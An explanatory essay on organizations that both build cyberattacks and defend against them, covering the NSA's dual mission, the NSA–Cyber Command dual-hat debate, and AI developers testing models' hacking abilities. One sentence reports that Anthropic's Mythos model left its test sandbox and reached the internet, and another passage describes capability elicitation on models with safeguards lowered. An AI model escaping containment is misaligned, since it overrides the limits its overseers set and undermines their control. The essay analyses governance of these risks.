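# Organizations that both build offensive capabilities and defend against them

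## What it means to build attacks and defend against them

An organization has a dual mission when it develops means of attack or spying and also defends others against them. The best-documented case is the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign networks to gather intelligence and also secures the computers of the American military and intelligence services. In NSA's *In Discussion with Curt Dukes (IAD)* (2015), the head of its defensive side said the agency had done both jobs for over six decades. For part of that time, its director has also commanded US Cyber Command, the military's force for operations on computer networks. Anthropic and OpenAI, two AI companies, have recently come to a similar position. They test how well their models can break into computers, and they also sell security products that run on the same models.

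People have long disagreed about whether one organization should both build attacks and defend against them. Much of the disagreement is about how much the two kinds of work overlap. They overlap almost completely at the start and much less later.

### One flaw, two uses

In a hypothetical example, a company makes a router, the box that connects an office's computers to the internet. The router has a login page for its administrator. The program behind the page reserves memory for a 64-character username but never checks how many characters arrive. If someone sends 300, the extra characters overwrite neighbouring memory, where the router stores the location of the next instruction it will run. Someone who chooses those characters carefully can make the router run their own commands without a password.

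The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use. The method of using it to take over the router is an exploit. Until the maker learns of the flaw, security people call it a zero-day, because the maker has had no days to fix it. The glossary of NIST, the US government's standards institute, defines a *zero day attack* as one that uses a "previously unknown" vulnerability. The maker's correction, here perhaps a single line that rejects long usernames, is a patch.

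Suppose an engineer at a government agency finds the flaw. If she works in signals intelligence, spying by intercepting communications or breaking into networks, her team will write an exploit, look for the same router in a foreign ministry and copy what passes through it. The method works only while the flaw stays open, so the team keeps quiet. If she works in information assurance, the older official name for protecting one's own communications and computer systems, her team will tell the maker privately and publish the flaw after a set time for repairs, a practice called coordinated disclosure. NIST's *information assurance* entry also includes restoring damaged systems. *NSA seeks to reassure on merging cyber defense, offense*, from the trade news site CyberScoop, crudely describes one side of the NSA as looking for holes to patch and the other as looking for the same holes to keep them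 open as long as possible.

Disclosure can also help attackers. An attacker who has never heard of the router flaw can compare the old software with the new, find the added line and attack every office that has not yet installed the update. Axios, in *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), reported on Anthropic research in which the company's model Mythos Preview turned newly disclosed vulnerabilities into working exploits in hours instead of weeks. At that speed, a patch gives much less protection to an office that updates its router once a month.

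The two uses of a flaw did not always conflict so badly. Clarke, Morell and colleagues (2013) explain why in *Liberty and Security in a Changing World*, the report of a panel that President Obama appointed after leaks about NSA surveillance. When the military ran its own equipment, commanders could secretly order their own people to deal with a problem while spies went on using it against everyone else. Now soldiers, civilians and adversaries buy much the same products, and private companies own most of the infrastructure the military depends on, so nobody can send a fix to all the owners in secret. In the example, the ministry and the agency's own offices may use the same router, so if the agency chooses to keep listening to the ministry, it also leaves its own offices exposed.

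### Why the two jobs end up together

One reason to house the two teams together, despite this conflict, is that separate organizations would have to recruit from the same small pool of people. Both teams start by finding the router flaw, and few people can do that. Dickie George, who once ran the NSA's defensive directorate, told CyberScoop that "it's the same people, the same techniques". Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the agency, complained to the magazine FCW (2016) that the defensive side had good people but too few of them.

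Defenders also learn by attacking. A bank that wants to test its network hires penetration testers, who try to break in and report how they did it. A red team does the same while imitating a particular enemy. Lohn (2025) observes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that few people can imitate expert attackers, so few organizations get a proper test. An agency that attacks foreign networks every day has such people on its staff. Inglis argued to CyberScoop that attackers and defenders now work on one global network, and that it would be close to a mistake not to use what one mission has taught in the other. The NSA still lists combined defence and offence operations among the functions of its cybersecurity arm.

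The argument is sound for finding and testing flaws, but weaker for everything else. Lohn warns that people easily overstate the similarity. Requiring a second proof of identity at login and rewriting old code in a language that prevents memory errors have no offensive counterpart, and defenders have no use for a network of untraceable servers. For the router, somebody must persuade thousands of offices to install the patch, and a spy's training doesn't help with that. Clarke and colleagues accepted that individual experts learn by both breaking in and keeping intruders out, but held that offensive and defensive experts could keep collaborating from separate agencies. The shared skills therefore justify a regular exchange of people and findings, but do not by themselves justify a single chief or budget.

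The overlap is closer in AI models than in a staff whose members can move between attack and defense, because a single model has both skills. A company can split its staff into separate teams, but it can't split a model's skills that way. Anthropic wrote that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to exploit flaws, and that the improvements that made the model better at patching them also made it better at exploiting them.

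It also has to find out the most the model can do by deliberately drawing out its dangerous abilities, a practice called capability elicitation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the usual techniques. Testers write better prompts, give the model a command line or other tools, take the best of many attempts, or have several copies criticize one another. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have. A tester who only asks the model a question may therefore badly underestimate its abilities.

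For these tests, companies often reduce the model's safeguards, meaning the refusals, filters and monitoring that stop ordinary users from getting dangerous help. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy of testing a version with a "negligible rate of safety-based refusals". The same developer treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's ability, because better techniques will come along. In the router example, the company might give such a version a copy of the router's software on a closed network and ask for a working exploit. If the model succeeds, the company has measured the danger, but it also has the exploit and a method for producing more. It can then offer the model to the router's maker as a tool for finding flaws.

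Some researchers want defenders to build attacking systems deliberately. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that small targets used to be protected because skilled attackers were scarce and nobody would spend months on a tailored attack against them, and that AI agents remove this protection. They would confine offensive agents to audited practice networks and pass the lessons on to agents that can only defend. Their argument depends on attackers getting the capability anyway, from models they run themselves, where a company's safeguards don't apply. If that is right, not building such systems mostly hurts defenders. But if only a few careful developers have the strongest capability for a time, each new offensive system is one more thing that could be stolen, and its benefit has to outweigh that risk.

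### Five questions about a dual mission

The most direct question about any such organization is who decides when its missions conflict, such as whether to patch a flaw in a router or exploit it. Clarke and colleagues feared that offensive staff who have found a way in "may be reluctant to have a patch that blocks their own access", though Inglis told FCW that tying the two sides of the NSA more closely together would not lead it to keep more flaws secret. In a company, executives may make this choice with no law governing it. *What's the Best Way to Defend Against AI Hacking*, published by CEPA, a Washington policy institute, contrasts AI developers with defence contractors, who build to government specifications, and concludes that the developers "are writing the rules themselves".

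Attack and defence also compete for money and leaders' attention, and the results of attack are easier to see. A successful break-in puts intercepted messages on a minister's desk, whereas patching a router produces nothing visible. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, uses the economics of delegation to explain the general problem. Some tasks help each other, while others are substitutes, meaning that effort on one makes success at the other harder. Biber argues that when an agency's tasks are substitutes and its overseers can measure only some of them, the agency will neglect the rest, even if its staff want exactly what the overseers want, because rewards follow measurements. Patching and spying are substitutes when both depend on the same router. This fits Inglis's remark to FCW that the defensive budget had lagged because defence was a "harder sell" to lawmakers. *Unpacking the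 Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), a study of many US federal agencies, offers broader support. It found that agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they had to take conflicting stances towards the same targets. At an AI company, the easily measured goal is more likely to be revenue, and the neglected one may be whatever delays a release.

Defence also depends on whether outsiders trust the defenders. The router's maker can get expert help from the agency only by opening its code to the agency, and it will hesitate if it suspects that spies will read the code too. If it holds back, it loses that help even if no spy would ever have read the code. A range of experts told Clarke and colleagues that they doubted the NSA's commitment to its defensive mission. George, who worked there for four decades, told CyberScoop that he had faced the problem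 throughout his career. According to the same article, the agency worked with Microsoft for almost two years on one weakness in password handling, the kind of long cooperation that suspicion puts at risk.

A fourth question, which matters most for AI, is whether the organization that measures a danger gains from the result. A developer that wants to release a model benefits from a low score, but it can also benefit from a high one, because an alarming test is good publicity for a security product. The newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* acknowledged that Anthropic's caution over Mythos might be justified but said it had "elements of a publicity stunt". That is an opinion, and a motive doesn't prove that a measurement is false, but it is hard for outsiders to check. When the research group Epoch AI tried in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, some of the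 evidence it found for the model's abilities came from reports by Anthropic's partner firms.

Finally, an organization that only defends holds fewer things that can do harm if they get out. Exploits and knowledge can both leak. The Washington Times (2017) wrote of the US government "losing control of classified hacking tools" that attackers then used on a wide scale. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, cautions that methods for eliciting more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share. With AI, the system being tested may itself get out. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos had left its sandbox, the closed environment for tests, and connected to the internet.

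### Five degrees of separation

The remedies range from light to heavy, and an organization can adopt several at once. The lightest is an information barrier, a rule or technical limit that stops one part of an organization from seeing or using what another part knows. For example, the defenders can receive the router maker's code in a file that the spies cannot open. A barrier is meant to prevent the misuse of confidential information and so win trust, but outsiders can seldom inspect it, and it doesn't change budgets or who makes decisions. It also restricts the exchange of information that justified combining attack and defense. If the barrier works in both directions, spies who see a foreign service breaking into the same router cannot warn the defenders. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* lists neglected goals and coordination failures among the risks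 of separating conflicting missions inside one organization.

An organization can leave its teams as they are and adopt a written procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or use it. The procedure sets out who must have a say, what they must weigh and what happens if they cannot agree. It is meant to stop the unit that found the flaw from deciding alone. The U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) uses "equities" to mean the competing government interests in a flaw, and it favors disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. Such a procedure takes time, during which affected systems remain vulnerable, and it covers only the flaws that someone submits. Much also depends on whether the other participants can block a decision or only comment on it. Biber calls agencies that only comment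 on one another's decisions "lobbyists", and finds that little enforcement follows unless their common superior takes an interest.

If offence and defence have separate heads, each mission has a leader who answers for it alone. Defence has someone to argue for its budget, and one person's preference for intelligence coups doesn't settle every dispute. Clarke and colleagues recommended separate heads for the NSA and Cyber Command, though that would separate spying from combat and leave spying and defence in one organization. But disputes between two heads go to whoever oversees both, usually someone busier and with less technical knowledge, and joint work slows down until that person decides.

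Separate organizations have their own budgets, staff and lines of reporting. Clarke and colleagues wanted the NSA's defensive directorate to become one, mainly to remove the conflict of interest and rebuild trust with industry. In 2016 the NSA instead merged the directorate with its spying arm. A split requires two sets of scarce experts, and Biber notes that if the two bodies still have to coordinate, the old conflict can reappear between them. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) offers some theoretical support for this objection. In its formal model, competing missions blur an agency's priorities, but combining them can still work better than separating them where the underlying tasks need coordination. A sensible split would therefore come after the shared part of the work. Separating the spies from the people who get router patches installed would do little harm compared with separating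 the people who find the flaws from those who test the patches.

The strongest remedy is to have an outside judge make the decision, or measure the danger, because the judge has no stake in the attack or in the sale of the defence. This can work even if the organization keeps both missions. Biber's model is the Endangered Species Act, under which a wildlife agency reviews other federal agencies' projects and citizens can sue if the review is lax. He thinks this is probably the most effective way to make an agency attend to a goal it would rather neglect. It is also slow and contentious. At the Port of Oakland in California, where several agencies with narrow purposes each held a veto, years of reviews and lawsuits failed to settle whether and how to dredge the bay. A judge of exploits or AI models must also recruit from the same small pool of experts as the organization it judges, and it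 must see the dangerous material itself, which creates another place for that material to leak from.

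## One leader for the NSA and Cyber Command

Since 2010 one officer has led both the NSA, which spies on foreign networks, and US Cyber Command, which disrupts or damages them. Officials call this arrangement the dual-hat. The two jobs often conflict over the same computer, and the officer decides which takes priority. Presidents, generals and members of Congress have argued about the arrangement largely in public, so outsiders can see some of the benefits and drawbacks of having one person decide. Both jobs involve attack, so the dual-hat doesn't settle whether spies and defenders belong together.

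### How the two posts came together

The Pentagon first tried to keep spying and cyberattack apart. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, its leaders disliked the idea of one organization both collecting intelligence and destroying targets in wartime, according to *Much Ado About Nothing?* by Sulmeyer (2017), who worked in the Pentagon's cyber policy office from 2012 to 2015. In 2002 they made Strategic Command, a military headquarters, responsible for cyberspace. One body under it guarded the military's own networks and another prepared attacks. The second needed so much of what the NSA already had that the Pentagon put the NSA's director, then General Michael Hayden, in charge of it. In 2010 Defense Secretary Robert Gates merged the two bodies into Cyber Command and kept the NSA's director as commander.

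Cyber Command initially relied on the NSA's people, equipment and other resources, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Most observers thought this would be temporary. Chesney (2020) explains in *Ending the “Dual-Hat” Arrangement for NSA and Cyber Command?* that the plan was for the NSA to support Cyber Command until it had enough staff, tools and access to foreign networks to leave.

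The NSA spies under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which covers intelligence, while Cyber Command fights under Title 10, which covers the armed forces. *To Split or Not to Split* (Kohse and Mirasola, 2017) quotes Hayden as saying that the NSA may not destroy or alter other people's information, harm their networks, or take over their computers to cause physical destruction. In the U.S. Code's *Unified combatant command for cyber operations*, Congress gave Cyber Command the mission of directing military operations in cyberspace. That section does not authorize activities that the Pentagon would have to report to the intelligence committees of Congress if it did them as intelligence work.

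If an operator breaks into the computer that an enemy army uses to pay its soldiers and copies the payroll, she is gathering intelligence under Title 50. If she deletes the payroll, she is carrying out a military operation under Title 10. The break-in is the same in both cases, and often the tools and the person are too. The legal separation is also less strict than it looks. Kohse and Mirasola note that NSA staff may gather intelligence in support of a military operation, that no existing law stops Cyber Command from conducting a Title 50 operation, and that many people hold roles in both organizations.

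### Listening or striking

If the operator deletes the payroll, the enemy will know that someone is inside the network. Its technicians will look for the way in and close it, and the NSA will lose whatever it was reading there. If the strike disables the computer altogether, the NSA can no longer read anything on it.

Commanders have long had to choose between acting on intercepted messages and protecting their source. *Should NSA and CYBERCOM Split?* (Chesney, 2017) argues that this choice comes up more often with computers and is harder to avoid, because the same exploit is often used for both spying and attacking. An army that learns of a convoy from intercepted radio can send a scout plane over it before attacking, so that the enemy thinks the plane found it. An operator who wipes a disk through a hidden entry point has no similar way to disguise the source.

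The leader of both organizations has to weigh the value of a strike against the intelligence it could lose. Suppose the NSA's access to an enemy network yields intelligence worth 10 units a month and would last another 12 months, for a total of 120. Cyber Command could use the same access for a strike worth 60, with a 60% chance that the enemy discovers the access and closes it. The expected loss of intelligence is 0.6 × 120 = 72, so a neutral leader keeps listening. A leader who values intelligence at only 70% of its true worth estimates the loss at 0.7 × 72 = 50.4 and strikes, which leaves the country 12 units worse off on average.

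In general, a leader strikes when

S > w × p × V

where S is the value of the strike, p the chance of exposure, V the value of the remaining intelligence, and w the weight the leader puts on intelligence. A neutral leader has a w of 1. With w at 0.7, the leader goes wrong only on strikes worth between 50.4 and 72, and decides every other case as a neutral leader would. A leader who overvalues intelligence errs the other way. With w at 1.3, the loss looks like 93.6, and the leader turns down strikes worth between 72 and 93.6 that would have been worthwhile.

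The decision depends just as much on the chance of exposure, which nobody knows exactly. If that chance is below 50%, the strike worth 60 becomes the right choice. If the exploit also opens a second network of equal value, and the enemy cuts off access to both on discovering it, the expected loss doubles to 144.

If two people led the two organizations and each counted the other's mission at half its worth, they would disagree about every strike worth between 36 and 144. Cyber Command's commander would count the loss as 36 instead of 72 and want every strike worth more than 36. The NSA's director would halve the value of the strike and agree only to strikes worth more than 144. If the NSA controlled the access and nobody could overrule its director, the country would forgo all the worthwhile strikes valued between 72 and 144, a much wider range of mistakes than the single leader made with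 either tilt.

A neutral referee, such as the defense secretary or the White House, could settle each dispute correctly by comparing the strike's value with the expected loss of 72. But the referee needs to know the chance of exposure, and the people best placed to estimate it work for the NSA. If they believe it is 40% and their director reports 60%, the expected loss appears to be 72 instead of 48, and the referee blocks a strike worth 60 that should have gone ahead. A referee can also take too long. Suppose a strike is worth 100 this week and nothing next week, when the enemy replaces its equipment. Striking at once has an expected gain of 28, and a referee who takes three weeks to decide loses all of it. That is more than twice the 12 lost by the leader who undervalued intelligence and struck when he shouldn't have. Which arrangement does better depends on how strongly a single leader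 favors one mission and how quickly opportunities pass.

### The campaign against the Islamic State

The war against the Islamic State tested the arrangement while Admiral Michael Rogers held both posts. As Chesney recounts, the Washington Post reported in July 2016 that Cyber Command's operations against the group's payments, messages and propaganda had started slowly and frustrated Pentagon leaders. By September, Defense Secretary Ashton Carter and James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, reportedly wanted to split the posts. A senior military official told the Post that Carter and his aides had come to believe that intelligence was winning at the expense of the cyber war, "whether or not it's true". In the terms of the example, Carter and his aides thought Rogers's w was well above 1.

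Later events gave Rogers some support. The New York Times reported that Cyber Command's attacks were consistently disappointing because the group's recruiting and communications sites came back almost as fast as the command took them down. A strike that would be worth 60 if a site stayed down for months may be worth only 10 if the site returns in a week, which is too little to justify risking a loss of 72. Chesney concludes that Rogers may well have been right to weigh intelligence as he did. The evidence doesn't quite vindicate him, though, because officials had told the Post that the command lacked the right staff and a full set of tools for this enemy, so a better-prepared force might have done more lasting damage. Outsiders also know little about the strikes that Rogers turned down.

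The same campaign exposed a limit of the dual-hat. Some of the group's material was on servers in other countries, including European allies. The CIA, the State Department and the FBI learned that Cyber Command planned to operate there without telling those governments, and feared this would damage their own cooperation with them. The officer who led the NSA and Cyber Command could not settle the dispute, so it went to the National Security Council, where it took weeks. This shows how slow outside arbitration can be, though a dispute between separate leaders of the NSA and Cyber Command would involve fewer parties.

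Rogers's judgment may also have mattered less than the procedures under him. *Cyber Command, the NSA, and Operating in Cyberspace* (Schoka, 2019) argues that Cyber Command copied its approval process from the NSA, whose work depends on staying hidden, and adopted the agency's caution with it. An intruder can log in with a stolen password, which is hard to detect, or exploit a flaw, which is more likely to set off alarms. Schoka writes that Cyber Command's reviewers examine operations that exploit flaws more severely and dislike operations with noticeable effects. Yet the command exists to produce such effects, and Schoka lists its usual aims as to deny, degrade, disrupt, deceive or destroy.

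Schoka adds that the NSA has something close to a veto. Cyber Command depends on it for training, office space and intelligence, and would risk all three by disputing targets with it. Schoka was a serving Cyber Command officer, so he saw the process from one side. As a small example of it, he needed approval from the NSA and two Army and Cyber Command offices to publish his article, which took just under two months, longer than he had spent writing it. If he is right about the procedures, a new commander would not be enough to fix the problem, because staff would still apply the same rules to proposals before they reached the commander.

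### Arguments over a split

The best-known call for a split came in 2013, when Clarke and colleagues recommended that the same official not lead both the NSA and Cyber Command (Recommendation 24). They pointed out that standard military doctrine doesn't put intelligence officers in control of combat. They also noted that the NSA already supported the military command running the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan without sharing a chief with it, and thought it could support Cyber Command the same way. They expected the risk of having a single commander to grow as Cyber Command matured.

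They were concerned about civilian control as well as military efficiency. They proposed that the Senate confirm the NSA's director and that the president consider a civilian for the post, so that the public could see that an agency with extraordinary surveillance powers was under civilian control. The dual-hat arrangement rules out a civilian director because the same person must also lead Cyber Command, and the U.S. Code requires a four-star officer in that job.

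Obama kept the dual-hat arrangement in December 2013. Sulmeyer writes that senior leaders thought it was too soon to split the roles because Cyber Command still relied too much on the NSA's people and services. Obama had changed his mind by the time he issued his *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2017* (Obama, 2016). He wrote that the arrangement had once been appropriate for a fledgling command, but that Cyber Command had since matured. He wanted separate leaders who could each devote themselves to one mission, with a gradual transition during which the NSA would keep supporting Cyber Command.

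Many people think the two jobs are too much for one person. Kohse and Mirasola report the arguments that either job would be more than full-time work and that a commander with only one organization to lead could argue harder for its money and staff. Chesney reports a different argument from the security expert Dmitri Alperovitch. If a foreign government finds an American intruder and can tell which organization sent it, a clearer separation would help it judge whether it has found a spy or the start of an attack. That would make a dangerous overreaction less likely. This benefit is plausible but would shrink if the two organizations kept using the same tools.

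The main defense of the dual-hat is speed. Demchak (2021), in *Five Reasons Not to Split Cyber Command from the NSA*, argues that cyber weapons must be tailored to particular targets and need constantly refreshed intelligence, and that one boss over both organizations can quickly tell the intelligence staff what an operation needs. Under two bosses, staff could learn to put off awkward requests by demanding that they be sent in writing through the chain of command. She also thinks the two organizations would compete for experts whom they now share fairly easily. Schoka hopes a split would make Cyber Command bolder, but she doubts it, because the command's lawyers would remain and the NSA's director would become another outside chief who could object to its plans.

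A single leader is also easier to hold responsible. If a strike loses the country a valuable source, the defense secretary and Congress know whose decision it was, whereas two chiefs could blame each other. But two chiefs who disagree have to take their dispute to someone above them, who then learns of the choice. One officer in charge of both organizations can resolve the same conflict privately, and overseers may never hear of it.

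President Biden's administration asked General Joseph Dunford, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to lead a small team reviewing the arrangement. The team had no power to pass judgment, but its report at the end of 2022 pointed strongly towards keeping the dual-hat, according to *Unfinished business for Trump* in The Record, a cybersecurity news site. General Paul Nakasone, who held both posts at the time, later said the review had found "compelling evidence for retaining the existing structure". General Dan Caine, who became chairman in 2025, also wrote that the arrangement had helped each organization do better than it could alone. These are informed opinions, but much of the public testimony for the dual-hat comes from officers who have held both posts or from their military superiors, and the review's detailed evidence has had little public scrutiny.

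The central disagreement is over whether the NSA would keep helping Cyber Command if its director no longer led the command. A former official told the Post in 2016 that after a split, bureaucratic walls would go up and the NSA would stop giving Cyber Command the information it needed. Sulmeyer, who saw Cyber Command's dependence on the NSA firsthand, compared it to a mixture of hostage-taking and Stockholm syndrome in which each side kept forgetting which was the hostage. One day Cyber Command would demand the NSA's support, and the next it would concede that the agency had more important work. He thought a single leader could break such a deadlock. He still favored an eventual split, provided the White House and the defense secretary reached a clear understanding with the new NSA director and then monitored whether the agency kept helping.

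Chesney similarly thinks the dual-hat isn't obviously the only way to manage the conflict, but insists that something credible must take its place. In the worked example, that means a referee who can get honest estimates and decide before the opportunity passes. Simply appointing a second leader would leave the NSA in control of the access, with less reason to share it.

### The conditions Congress set

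Congress was not willing to leave the question to the president. In section 1642 of the defense act for 2017, which Obama signed in December 2016, it barred a split until the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs jointly certify that it will not pose unacceptable risks to Cyber Command's effectiveness. They must also certify six conditions:

1. Cyber Command and the NSA each have infrastructure sufficient for their own missions.
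2. The military has sound systems for planning and commanding cyber operations, and for preventing conflicts between them.
3. Its cyber tools and weapons can achieve the effects it needs.
4. It can collect intelligence and prepare the ground for cyber operations.
5. It can train its people, test its capabilities and rehearse its missions.
6. The cyber mission force, a body of 133 teams, has reached full operational capability.

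Obama wanted the split but objected to the conditions. He called them unnecessary and bureaucratic, and argued that the executive branch should decide how to organize its commands. Chesney thought in 2017 that the conditions would not be hard to meet, because most were so general that officials could certify them once the political will existed. Only the sixth set a definite requirement, which the teams met in 2018, according to Schoka.

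In late 2019 Congress tightened two of the conditions. Cyber Command must now be able to acquire or develop its own tools, weapons and accesses (ways into foreign networks), not just have enough of them. Its teams must also have shown that they can disrupt adversaries, defend the Pentagon's network and support other military commands. The same law requires the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence to brief Congress regularly on relations between the two organizations.

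These rules mostly test whether Cyber Command could manage without the NSA. Only the second condition covers disputes between the missions, and Chesney doubted that its general wording would make officials think hard enough about who would settle them. The law also sets no formal procedure for the certification. A former Cyber Command official told The Record that a president could declare the dual-hat over on a sheet of paper and have his leadership sign it. In practice, much of the protection comes from requiring two signatures, one of them from the country's most senior military officer.

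### Two attempts to end it

The 2017 act also required the president to move Cyber Command out from under Strategic Command and make it a full combatant command, one of the military's top-level commands. President Trump did so in August 2017 but put off appointing a separate commander, according to War on the Rocks' *Getting to Ground Truth on the Elevation of U.S. Cyber Command*.

The first serious attempt at a split came in December 2020, weeks before Trump left office. Political appointees at the Pentagon sent a proposal to General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, whose signature the law required. Adam Smith, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, wrote to Milley and the acting defense secretary, Christopher Miller, alarmed by reports that the department was acting without consulting Congress or meeting the conditions. Milley effectively killed the plan, The Record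 reported. The requirement held because he refused to go along.

Trump's advisers revived the idea after his election in 2024. In April 2025 his administration dismissed General Timothy Haugh, who held both posts, and Wendy Noble, his civilian deputy at the NSA. Officials planned to name a new deputy and then review the dual-hat arrangement. If they ended it, the NSA would get its first civilian director. Lieutenant General William Hartman led both organizations in the meantime, and told senators that the arrangement let him act as quickly as operations required.

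The Record's *Cyber Command, NSA to remain under single leader as officials shelve plan* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the administration had given up the idea by about September. Senior officials had concluded that dissolving the arrangement would take up to three years and putting the two organizations back together would take another three. Caine also favored the dual-hat, and a split would have needed his signature under the 2017 act. The White House published no formal decision, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told senators in June that he reserved the right to revisit the question.

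Estimates of how long a split would take had grown a great deal. In 2017, Kohse and Mirasola reported Hayden's view that Cyber Command could stop relying on the NSA in as little as nine months. In 2024, a former official guessed to The Record that carrying out a split might take up to a year. The figures may not be comparable, since the six-year estimate includes rebuilding both organizations. Still, the longer the two share staff and equipment, the more there is to duplicate or divide. One argument for a split that Chesney lists is that the shared arrangement, which was meant to last only until Cyber Command could stand alone, gave it less reason to learn to do so.

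Congress then added another obstacle in the defense act that Trump signed in December 2025, which bars the Pentagon from spending money to "reduce or diminish" the responsibilities, authorities or organizational oversight of Cyber Command's commander. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) and The Record's *Trump signs defense bill allocating millions for Cyber Command* both describe the clause as preserving the dual-hat arrangement.

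The Record reported in 2025 that Trump had chosen Hartman to keep both jobs, but they went to General Joshua Rudd, a special forces officer whom the Senate confirmed in March 2026. Rudd took over on March 20, according to Intelligence Online's *Joshua Rudd, l'officier des forces spéciales au chevet d'une NSA convalescente* (2026), by which time the NSA had lost nearly 2,000 staff since Trump returned to office.

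Novelly (2026), in *Senate rejects Cyber Force push as debate over cyber structure continues*, reported in June that a Senate committee had voted down a proposal for a separate cyber service under the Army but advanced provisions examining Cyber Command's role and resources. A new service could recruit and train cyber troops without changing who leads the NSA, so the vote left the dual-hat as it was. In September Rudd began a rapid reorganization of the NSA. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reported that it was unclear how this would affect the agency's relationship with Cyber Command.

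## Where governments house their cyber defenders

General Rudd's reorganization moves the NSA's defenders within the agency for the third time in ten years. Until 2016 they had their own unit, the Information Assurance Directorate. The NSA then merged it with the spying arm, set up a separate directorate for defence again in 2019, and announced a "mission center" for cybersecurity in September 2026. These changes concern whether the people who close security holes should work beside the people who exploit them, and for the same boss. The dual-hat debate is a separate one, about who should command the NSA's hackers and Cyber Command's.

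### The case for a separate agency

In 2013 Clarke and colleagues recommended making the directorate a separate agency of the Defense Department, outside the NSA (Recommendation 25). It would have answered to the defense secretary's cyber policy office instead of intelligence officials. They thought it would ideally form the core of the cyber work at the Department of Homeland Security, the civilian department that leads on cyber defense. They chose the Defense Department because they expected Congress to oppose moving the money out of the defense budget.

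Those who wanted to move the defenders into a new organization feared that spies would resist patches and that managers would overlook daily defense work. They also hoped the new organization would regain industry's trust. The move would have given the defenders a chief who could urge the defense secretary to support a patch, though it would not have made the spies more willing to accept patches.

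More fundamentally, they argued that protecting the military's own equipment, which commanders could have repaired quietly, had become a shrinking part of cyber security, and that a fix for a commercial product reaches too many owners to stay secret. As a rough illustration, suppose that each organization told about a secret patch has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it. If 50 military offices need the patch, the chance that it stays secret is 0.999^50, or about 95%. If 5,000 companies need it, the chance is 0.999^5000, or less than 1%.

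In January 2020, the day before Microsoft released a patch for a serious Windows flaw, the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2020) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company had already quietly sent the fix to branches of the US military and to firms that run important internet infrastructure. The recipients had reportedly signed nondisclosure agreements. Microsoft replied that it gives out early versions only for laboratory tests, and that recipients may not install them on working systems. On either account, a small group bound by contract did not keep the flaw quiet until the patch came out.

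The government can't repair its own copies of a commercial product and go on exploiting everyone else's. Clarke and colleagues concluded that spying and defence "conflict more fundamentally than before", and that this supported separating the two. Somebody in government would still have to decide whether a particular flaw gets a patch, so separation helps only if defenders inside a spy agency argue less freely, or win less often, than defenders outside it would. The panel described a potential conflict of interest and did not say that it had found the NSA neglecting a patch.

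A separate agency might also hear less of what the spies learn. The panel said that collaboration "could and must occur" after a split, but Recommendation 25 includes nothing to make the spies share information that the agency could use to close off their access.

### The merger of 2016

Obama did not adopt the recommendation, and just over two years later the NSA did the reverse. Its director, Admiral Michael Rogers, presented a reorganization called NSA21 to his staff on February 4, 2016. The public announcement, NSA (2016), described a two-year plan with six new directorates for staff and support, purchasing, outside relations, operations, technical capabilities and research. None had defence as its only job. The new Directorate of Operations took in the operational parts of both the spying and defensive directorates, and most of the remaining defensive work went to the Capabilities Directorate.

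The NSA's defensive arm was much smaller than its spying arm. The blog emptywheel's *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President's Review Group Recommendation* quotes a Washington Post report that put the defenders at about 3,000 and the spying arm at about eight times as many. The intelligence historian Matthew Aid told CyberScoop that the spying arm was about twice the size of the defensive one. The NSA keeps its budget secret, so outsiders cannot settle the difference. Defenders would make up about one in nine of the two arms' combined staff by the Post's figures, and about one in three by Aid's.

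Rogers thought that the old structure separated people who needed to work together. He complained that the agency had created "two cylinders of excellence" with "walls of granite between them", according to The Washington Post's *NSA plans major revamp, merging offensive and defensive wings*. Representative Adam Schiff, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said the line between the offensive and defensive missions hardly existed any more, because a security flaw that needs patching at home is often a chance to collect intelligence abroad.

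Clarke and colleagues had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same fact. They focused on whether to patch a flaw, a decision on which the offensive and defensive missions conflict. NSA21 instead organized the agency around finding and understanding flaws, which both missions require.

An earlier director, Michael Hayden, had faced the same choice and kept the two sides apart. When he reorganized the NSA in 2000, he wanted a defensive organization that "was, and was seen to be, committed to defense", as quoted in *NSA Plans Controversial Restructure* (Hackett, 2016). He added that the two directorates' technology and operations had since increasingly overlapped. But that overlap did not resolve his concern about how the agency looked to outsiders.

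In *The NSA is massively reorganizing itself. That's going to hurt its credibility*, the political scientist Farrell also distinguished between the merger's effects inside and outside the agency. He thought it was a more rational use of resources internally but would damage the agency's credibility with outsiders, and he used cryptography to explain why. The NSA advises on the encryption standards American companies use, and companies abroad are likely to adopt the same standards. Good advice therefore makes the agency's own spying harder, while bad advice makes it easier. Outsiders can't easily tell which they have been given, and they already suspected a back door in one standard, Dual_EC_DRBG. Merging the advisers with the codebreakers gave them another reason to doubt the advice.

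Chris Inglis, the former deputy director, thought the merger had the opposite effect to the one such critics described. He told CyberScoop that because one directorate now answered for both missions, the spies had become as accountable for the success of defence as for that of spying. That would be a gain only if their superiors could measure defence as easily as spying, because, as Biber argues, effort goes to what overseers can measure. Inglis acknowledged that a large unit can overwhelm a small one, and urged the agency's leaders to protect the defenders' expertise.

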